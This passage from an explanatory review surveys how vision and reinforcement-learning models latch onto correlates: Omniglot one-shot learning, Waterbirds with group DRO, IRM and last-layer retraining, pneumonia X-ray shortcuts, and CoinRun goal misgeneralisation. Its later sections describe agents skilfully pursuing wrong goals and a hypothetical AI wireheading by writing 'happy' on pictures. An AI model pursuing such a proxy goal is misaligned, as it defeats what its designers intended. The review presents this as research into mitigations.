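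Another explanation is that children get better data. They touch objects, hear their names and choose where to look, whereas the models only received video. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* found that models recognised objects better when they learned from toddlers who looked at objects for longer. But a child's view had no general advantage in Orhan and Lake's comparison. A model trained on 200 hours of adults' headcam video scored 66%, and one trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips scored 75%.

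The order of experience can matter too. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that began blurred, nearly colourless and low in contrast, then gradually became clear. The schedule followed measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. With the same 1.5 million images, it raised the shape bias of one version of ResNet-50 from 34% to 70% and its accuracy from 63% to 65%. Another version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four percentage points of accuracy.

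On severe noise, blur and weather effects, Lu and colleagues' networks were about twice as accurate as networks trained only on clear pictures. The improvement on blur is less surprising than the one on noise, because the training included blur but not noise. Shuffling the training stages lowered shape bias, so the benefit didn't come only from seeing degraded pictures. At least some of the robustness that other models gained from larger datasets can therefore come from presenting the same images differently.

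### Characters learned from one example

A child who recognises a distorted cat already knows what cats look like. One-shot learning is a stricter test of how much experience a learner needs, because the learner gets only one example of a new concept. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, studied one-shot learning with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. It includes 20 drawings of each character and the path of the pen for each drawing.

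In the main test, a learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Models can first train on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

The researchers' own model, Bayesian program learning (BPL), treats a character as a small program for drawing it. A capital T, for instance, might be "draw a horizontal stroke, then draw a vertical stroke starting halfway along it". The model works as follows:

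1. From recorded pen movements in the training alphabets, it learns which short movements are common, how they combine into strokes, how strokes connect and how much people's drawings vary.
2. Given an image of a new character, it thins the ink to a line and proposes different ways in which a pen could have traced it.
3. It scores each proposal by how plausible the program is and how well the resulting drawing fits the image, then refines the best ones.
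4. To classify another image, it adjusts those programs to fit that image, allowing for ordinary variation in handwriting. It chooses the character whose program makes the image most probable.
5. To draw a new example, it runs a program again with slightly different movements.

If ψ is the character's program, θ the details of one particular drawing and I the image, the score in the third step follows Bayes' rule:

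P(ψ, θ | I) ∝ P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

The first factor is higher for programs with common movements and connections, the second is higher when the variation in carrying them out is ordinary, and the third is higher when the result looks like the image. Five short strokes could produce the same T, but the two-stroke program would usually score higher because it is a more likely way to draw a character. A second T with a slanted stem would still fit that program fairly well, but an L would not, because its strokes meet at their ends.

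BPL had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a simple convolutional network. People might have done better with more incentive, since they answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy.

BPL could also draw characters. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports that judges could tell its new examples of a character from people's only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When BPL invented characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. Its reconstructions of how a person had drawn a character were less convincing, and judges were right about those 59% of the time.

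### Built-in strokes or many small tasks

BPL succeeds partly because its designers built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, that strokes consist of smaller movements, and that a pen produces the image. BPL therefore needs few training alphabets, but strokes and pen movements would be of little use for recognising a cat in a photograph. Someone would have to choose different parts for a similar model of cats, perhaps bodies, limbs, fur and lighting. Ilievski and colleagues similarly say that knowledge-based methods in general combine familiar parts well, but only in limited settings.

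The main alternative is meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn from few examples. A prototypical network, for instance, trains on thousands of small classification tasks built from the training characters. In each task, it gets one or a few examples of each of several characters and has to match other drawings to them. It converts every drawing into a list of numbers and chooses the character whose examples are closest. Without needing any information about strokes, training adjusts the conversion so that drawings of the same character end up close together. This can also work for characters the network has never seen.

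The table gives error rates in percent on the original test, after training on 30 or five alphabets. Lake and colleagues consider five alphabets closer to a person's experience, since most people learn to read and write only one or a few.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL (2015) | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5 | 23.2 |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7 | 30.1 |
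| AttentiveMatcher (2021) | 2.5 | 21.0 |
| AttentiveMatcher, rotated characters added | 1.8 | 4.9 |

Prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0% in earlier reports, but the test was easier. The characters to be told apart came from different alphabets, and the training set included rotated copies of characters as extra classes. When Lake and colleagues retrained the network for the original test, its error rate rose to 13.7%.

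The AttentiveMatcher network in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) made fewer errors than both people and BPL. It is trained on pairs of drawings, using attention to compare their parts and judge whether they show the same character. It made no errors when it could also use the fact that each of the 20 test drawings matched a different character, which allows answers by elimination. When it was trained on five alphabets, its error rate was 21.0%, compared with 4.2% for BPL. Adding characters rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new classes cut AttentiveMatcher's error rate to 4.9%.

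Networks can therefore learn one-shot classification without a built-in theory of handwriting, and a simple way of generating more practice characters can replace much of the missing experience. By 2022, methods were so close to perfect on standard Omniglot classification that Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022), in *OmniPrint*, built a harder replacement. Omniglot's test drawings are clean and in the same format as the training drawings, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a network could recognise a newly learned character in fog or in a mosaic.

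Lake and colleagues also object that classification is only part of having a concept. A person who has seen one new letter can copy it, work out how someone drew it and invent others in the same style. In 2019 they knew of no neural network that performed all five of their tasks, and the networks that drew new examples often varied them too much or too little. They proposed giving networks more knowledge of how parts combine and how drawings are made, either built in or learned from recorded pen movements.

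When Polis and Ilin gave AttentiveMatcher the points along each pen path instead of images, its error rate on the original test rose from 2.5% to 14.5%, possibly because this version lacked convolutional layers. The model's ability to match strokes also did not carry over fully to photographs. A version trained on natural images worked well but did not beat the best existing methods, and it attended more to similar textures than to corresponding parts of objects.

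## Birds on the wrong background and training methods that target correlates

Seeing more examples does little to separate a concept from a correlate if the two occur together in nearly all of them. Researchers have therefore developed training methods that reduce a model's reliance on a known correlate. They often compare these methods on Waterbirds, a set of altered photographs in which most birds appear against their usual background.

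### Average and worst-group accuracy

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists the number of training pictures in each group:

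| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures correctly, or 95%. But it would mislabel every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero.

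Real networks do better than this rule but have the same weakness. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so even misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower it by only 1.2 points.

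The network labelled all its training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had evidently memorised many of these exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new birds on the wrong background.

### Why ordinary training uses the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the network settings θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse:

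minimise over θ: average of loss(θ; x, y) over all training pictures x with labels y

Relying on the background lowers the loss on 95% of the pictures and raises it on 5%, so the average falls. A perfect rule based on the bird would have an even lower loss, but training may not find it. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the loss. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarises evidence that networks trained this way learn simple functions before complex ones. Telling water from forest is probably simpler than telling a gull from a crow, because the colour and texture of most of the picture are enough.

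This tendency is called simplicity bias. In its extreme form, a network learns only the simplest useful feature and ignores more complex ones that would be more reliable. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the effect and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested larger networks on artificial data with several predictive features. In one dataset, a single threshold on one feature separated the classes, while the other features needed several. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Scrambling the simplest feature lowered AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0, so the networks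 were using only the simplest feature. Adding more complex features didn't change this.

Simplicity bias often helps, because simple rules tend to generalise well. It can also do harm, even when the data contain no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* found that even with balanced data, a network could do worse on groups that were more complex for it to learn.

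### Predictive features that people cannot see

People can see the backgrounds in Waterbirds and agree that they are irrelevant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that networks also use features that people cannot see, and that these features predict the right label on new photographs. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
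2. They chose a target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "dog" for every cat.
3. They altered the picture until the network gave it the target label. The alterations were so slight that the picture looked almost the same to a person.
4. They replaced the picture's label with the target label, so that a person would see a cat labelled "dog".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

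They repeated the experiment with a subset of ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible animals would call cats "dog" in the test and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, which it could do only by learning from the slight alterations.

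Ilyas and colleagues define these features mathematically. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that assigns a number to each picture x. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to every picture:

average of the minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) > 0

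A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. The experiment's alterations changed non-robust features to match the new labels and left robust ones, such as the visible shape of a cat, largely intact.

The correlation in Waterbirds comes from how researchers assembled the pictures, and a balanced set would remove it. Non-robust features, by contrast, are real regularities in photographs, so they also raise accuracy on held-out photographs from the same source. They are still correlates, because people don't use "cat" to mean a pattern of pixels they can't see. But training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't favor ears or tails over such patterns. People also can't sort photographs into groups by a feature they can't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making networks robust and interpretable requires building human preferences about features into training.

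Critics have questioned how much the experiment reveals about the features themselves. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* treats it as a case of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. It reports that a network can learn to classify correctly even from unaltered pictures with wrong labels, if a trained model supplied the labels, because they contain some of the information that model learned. On this view, the experiment is weaker evidence about which features carried the information, though the first network must still have learned that information from the original photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some alterations fool a network by exploiting weaknesses specific to its weights, without using predictive features.

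### Minimising the loss of the worst group

For correlates that people can identify, the most direct remedy is to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: maximum over groups g of the average loss on group g

As in the example of wolves and snow, a rule based on the animal that is right 90% of the time in every group has a lower average accuracy than the background rule. Group DRO would still favour the animal rule, because the background rule's worst-group accuracy is zero. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and increases the weights of groups with high losses, so their pictures change the network more.

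Group DRO was not enough by itself. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the correlate. A large network can fit every training picture almost perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups. The average loss and the highest group loss are then both near their minimum, so minimising either one does little to favour one rule over another.

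Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, for example with a strong penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training, which lowered accuracy on the rare groups once the network could no longer memorise them. Because small groups are easier to memorise, the team then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search of settings raised it to 91.4%. On CelebA, the same search gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for group DRO and 47.8% for ordinary training.

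Group DRO requires a group label for every training picture and assumes that test pictures come from some mixture of the same groups. It therefore offers no guarantee for a bird on a background missing from training, such as a car park. The labels don't have to be perfect, though. When the researchers replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the correct groups in a comparable test.

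### Looking for rules that work in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name the correlate. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed training on data from several environments, such as different places or times, and keeping only features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

They illustrate the idea with cows on grass and camels in deserts. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and each animal stands on its usual background in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from another. A grassy background then means an 80% chance of a cow in the first country and 90% in the second. No single rule for estimating the probability of a cow from the background is best in both countries, but a rule based on the animal's shape could be.

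IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the picture, and a classifier w, which turns them into an answer. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the goal is:

minimise over Φ and w: sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments

subject to: w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every training environment

Solving this exactly is difficult, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

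minimise over Φ: sum over e of [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if neither raising nor lowering the model's confidence would reduce the loss in that environment. A background rule tuned to 85% certainty would be overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second, so it would incur a penalty in both. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Colored MNIST from handwritten digits. The model has to classify each digit as below five or not, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that identifies every digit correctly will match the label 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

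IRM and group DRO should choose different rules in this example if the two training environments are the groups. The colour rule is right at least 80% of the time in both environments, compared with 75% for the digit rule. Group DRO would therefore favour colour, because it minimises the worst group's error. IRM should reject the colour rule because its reliability changes between environments. Group DRO could also find the digit rule, but only if someone grouped the pictures by both colour and label.

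IRM assumes that the training environments differ enough to expose the correlate and that the concept's relation to the label stays the same across environments. The paper's main theorem covers only linear models and requires more environments as the representation gets larger. The team could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments. The standard Waterbirds training set is a single environment, so IRM has no other environment to compare it with.

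### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and IRM both change how the whole network learns. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether that was necessary. They trained a ResNet-50 normally on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they tested it on the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background, this rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on such pictures. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight when both were present.

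Their method, called deep feature reweighting, keeps everything except the final layer, which combines the network's features into an answer. A new final layer then learns from a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. If φ(x) is the list of features for picture x, retraining adjusts only the weights w:

minimise over w: average of loss(w · φ(x), y) over the balanced set + λ × sum of the absolute values of w

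The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. The table compares results on Waterbirds, in percent. Ordinary training appears twice because the two teams' networks scored differently.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 63.7 | 97.0 |
| Sampling every group equally often | 88.0 | 95.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 |
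| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 |

All three remedies lower average accuracy when the test set has the same mixture of groups as the training set, because the background helps on most of those pictures. Sampling the groups equally did nearly as well as group DRO on the bird pictures, but on a language task it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

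Last-layer retraining requires group labels only for the balanced set, but the network must already have learned the concept's features. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck, so that the digit correlated with the vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of training pictures, the network's features still contained enough information to recognise the vehicle well. Earlier work had found extreme simplicity bias when the simple feature predicted the label perfectly.

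Other correlates affect the earlier layers more. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on the restyled pictures of Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% when the whole network is trained on them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

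### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for generalising to new domains, but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions, using a set of tests called DomainBed. Both researchers had helped develop IRM.

DomainBed includes seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained networks on all but one domain and tested them on the one left out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They chose the best settings either fairly, using only data from the training domains, or using data from the left-out domain, which shows what a method could do with settings that nobody could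 reliably have chosen in advance.

The table gives percent accuracy for four of the methods. CORAL trains a network to produce features with similar averages and variation in every domain.

| Method | All collections, fair choice | All collections, hidden domain used | Colored MNIST, fair choice | Colored MNIST, hidden domain used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
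| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

However the researchers chose the settings, no special method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard collections, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on the PACS collection, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that much of this performance came from using a larger network, altering the training pictures in varied ways and tuning carefully. Some earlier gains may have looked impressive only because the special methods were compared with weak ordinary networks.

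On Colored MNIST, IRM had an advantage of almost 12 points when the researchers used the hidden domain to choose its settings, but the advantage disappeared when they chose the settings without it. Networks that use colour score better on validation pictures from the training domains, so choosing settings by those scores favours ones that make IRM behave like ordinary training. The training data can therefore fail to determine which settings to choose, just as they can fail to determine which rule a network should learn.

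DomainBed doesn't prove that the special methods are useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that methods they did not test might do better, and that the gain of about two points from using the hidden domain suggests some room for improvement. They also question the tests. It isn't obvious that a network trained on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons, and anyone who needed it to do so could collect labelled cartoons.

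The methods also received different information. On Waterbirds, group DRO receives labels that identify the birds on the wrong background. In DomainBed, it receives only the domain of each picture, which may not indicate whether the picture breaks a correlation. The results are therefore compatible, and last-layer retraining helps explain why. Ordinary training often learns good features, but someone still has to supply evidence about which ones to trust. The more recent *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* supports this view. It found that many special methods significantly outperformed ordinary training on Waterbirds when the training set included the rare groups.

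### Pretrained vision-language models

Special training can still help models pretrained on far more data than an ImageNet network. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds, adding a stage of training designed to keep backgrounds from affecting their representations. This consistently outperformed established remedies, and worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training bird was on its usual background. But the method's designers knew the background was the correlate, so the result doesn't show that the models would be unaffected by one nobody had suspected.

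The choice of pictures within each group also matters. *Mind the Tail* (October 2026) compared ways of selecting a smaller training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. A selection that matched the group proportions of the paper's own method gave 63.7%, still below that method. With those proportions fixed, choosing difficult pictures gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%. This agrees with a 2025 finding by Dharmasiri and colleagues that the robustness of a model trained on a selected subset does not depend on group proportions alone.

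### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

In medicine, a correlate can come from the way hospitals work. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new patients. The table gives AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than one without.

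| Training data | New patients from the same source | Patients from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of only 0.733 among NIH patients and 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients. The combined AUC, which made the network look much better, was higher because nearly three quarters of the possible pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it had the first from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. A rule that ignored the X-rays and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

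To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
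| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in training, the better the networks did on new patients from the same hospitals. In Indiana, they did worse than networks trained with equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases, and the hospitals used different labelling methods. But the five training sets came from the same two hospitals and differed mainly in how the pneumonia cases were split between them, so this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

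The study's best-known detail is a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. The evidence about the token comes from a separate network the team trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia classifiers. That network was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average almost three quarters of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

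Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove such marks either. A network could always identify whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images afterwards, so they couldn't have labelled the groups for group DRO in advance.

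A classifier's performance can also fall from one set of patients to another at the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that the AUC of a COVID-19 classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays collected there over a longer period. The drop doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut, because the patients or the disease may also have changed.

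Testing at other hospitals can reveal a correlate that varies between them, but not one that is part of medical practice everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube could do well on X-rays from many hospitals and still miss the condition in untreated patients in the emergency department.

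## CoinRun and training data that fit more than one concept

Group DRO and last-layer retraining depend on exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. If every waterbird is on water, the labels can't show whether the bird or the background matters. The same problem arises when a program learns to act rather than label pictures, and it may become good at pursuing the wrong goal.

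### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to study reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied too much for the agent to succeed by memorising a few routes.

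The agent learned to complete these levels reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They distinguish this from a capability failure, such as running into the first enemy. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal could do much more harm than an incompetent agent, which may cause accidents.

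Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment in *CoinRun*, training an agent on 100,000 levels and testing it on 50,000 new ones with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels. This doesn't show that it usually aimed for the coin, because the coin is often on the way. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

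Other goals besides "go right", such as reaching the wall, also fitted the training levels. To test whether the agent had learned to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different correlates of the coin.

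The same paper describes three similar failures in mazes:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all.

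Unlike in the other cases, the right answer for the yellow gem isn't obvious. A yellow line doesn't show whether its colour or its shape is supposed to matter, so a person might also choose the gem.

### Distinguishing a wrong goal from a lack of skill

A low score doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of an agent's path through a level, written τ. One is that the path comes from a system pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it comes from a "device" d, which follows a fixed policy without pursuing a goal:

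p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of p(τ | R) × prior probability of R

p_device(τ) = sum over devices d of p(τ | d) × prior probability of d

By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low in the new setting but p_agent(τ) is, on average, greater than p_device(τ).

The researchers tried this calculation in a small grid maze where any open square could be the goal. One policy went directly to the place where the goal had been in training. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose. In CoinRun, the evidence for a wrong goal comes from tests of behaviour such as the permeable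 wall.

### Moving the coin in training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and tried spreading the coins evenly over the last 20% of each level instead. The resulting agent could get coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one.

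Similar variety helped less in the cheese maze. As the researchers enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, the agent did better when the cheese was elsewhere, but it kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large.

The 2% result also contrasts with Waterbirds, where networks trained in the ordinary way still relied on the background even though 5% of the pictures were exceptions. This may be because a network can memorise 56 photographs of waterbirds on land more easily than a large variety of computer-generated levels, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

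The remedy requires someone to realise in advance that the coin's position might matter. Designers can easily move a coin in a game, but they may not know which features of a more complicated task have always occurred together.

### Smiling faces and written words

The HappyFaces task poses the same problem with pictures. Stuart Armstrong, the lead researcher on the CoinRun rerun, described the idea in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In the labelled data, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written across them, and pictures of people who aren't smiling have "sad". A classifier that uses the word and one that uses the expression will give the same answer for every training picture. They would give different answers for a smiling face marked "sad", but the labelled data contain no such picture.

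Armstrong presented this as a toy version of wireheading, in which a system gets the signal of success without succeeding. If an AI system were assigned to make people happy but had learned to identify happiness by the word "happy", it could meet its learned goal by writing the word on everything.

Armstrong calls the more general problem model splintering. A concept works well within one picture of the world, then becomes ambiguous or stops applying when that picture changes. In his talk *"Generalised" models*, he gave the example of physics, where Aristotle's natural motions gave way to Newton's forces and later to curved space-time. Another example was a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose loyalties would soon conflict. The same process can occur in ordinary moral development, when a young child learns "well-behaved" as a single idea and later discovers that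 obeying rules and doing good are different things.

Armstrong calls extending a concept safely through such a change "concept extrapolation". The system first lists the concepts that fit its training data, such as "smiling" and "marked happy". It then either asks someone which one is meant or acts cautiously enough to do reasonably well under all of them.

Caution can be built into the mathematics. Suppose R₁ is the number of happy people and R₂ is the number of videos of happy people, and the system doesn't know which one its designers meant. Armstrong suggests maximising a combination such as:

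R = log(R₁) + log(R₂)

Adding logarithms ranks outcomes by the product of the two numbers. An outcome with 1,000 videos and one happy person has a product of 1,000, and one with 100 of each has a product of 10,000, so the second ranks higher. A simple sum would rank the first higher (1,001 to 200). The system would still make many unnecessary videos, but it would also make many people happy. This approach works only if the intended concept is on the list.

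### Classifiers that learn to disagree

Ordinary training produces one classifier, usually based on whichever feature is easiest to learn. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that looks for several classifiers. It needs labelled pictures and a second, unlabelled set in which the concept and its correlate sometimes appear separately. If the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, the unlabelled set might include a cow in a desert, which a classifier based on animals would label a cow and one based on scenery would label a camel.

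DivDis trains one network with two or more "heads", which are final layers that each give their own answer. It adjusts the whole network to minimise:

sum over heads of the loss on labelled pictures

\+ λ₁ × sum over pairs of heads of the mutual information between their answers on unlabelled pictures

\+ λ₂ × sum over heads of the mismatch between their answers and the expected share of each class

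The first term makes every head fit the labels. Mutual information measures how much one head's output reveals about another's. Suppose two heads each output "cow" for half of the unlabelled pictures. If they always agree, either output reveals the other, so the mutual information is one bit. It is also one bit if they always disagree, because one head's outputs are then the reverse of the other's, and both may be using the same feature. It is zero if the second head agrees with the first on half of the pictures the first calls "cow" and on half of the rest. The last term keeps a head from bringing the mutual information to zero by giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

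To choose between the heads, DivDis finds the unlabelled pictures on which they disagree most and has a person label a few of them. It keeps the head that labels the most of these correctly. A person could also choose without labelling any new pictures, by looking at which parts of an already labelled picture each head relies on.

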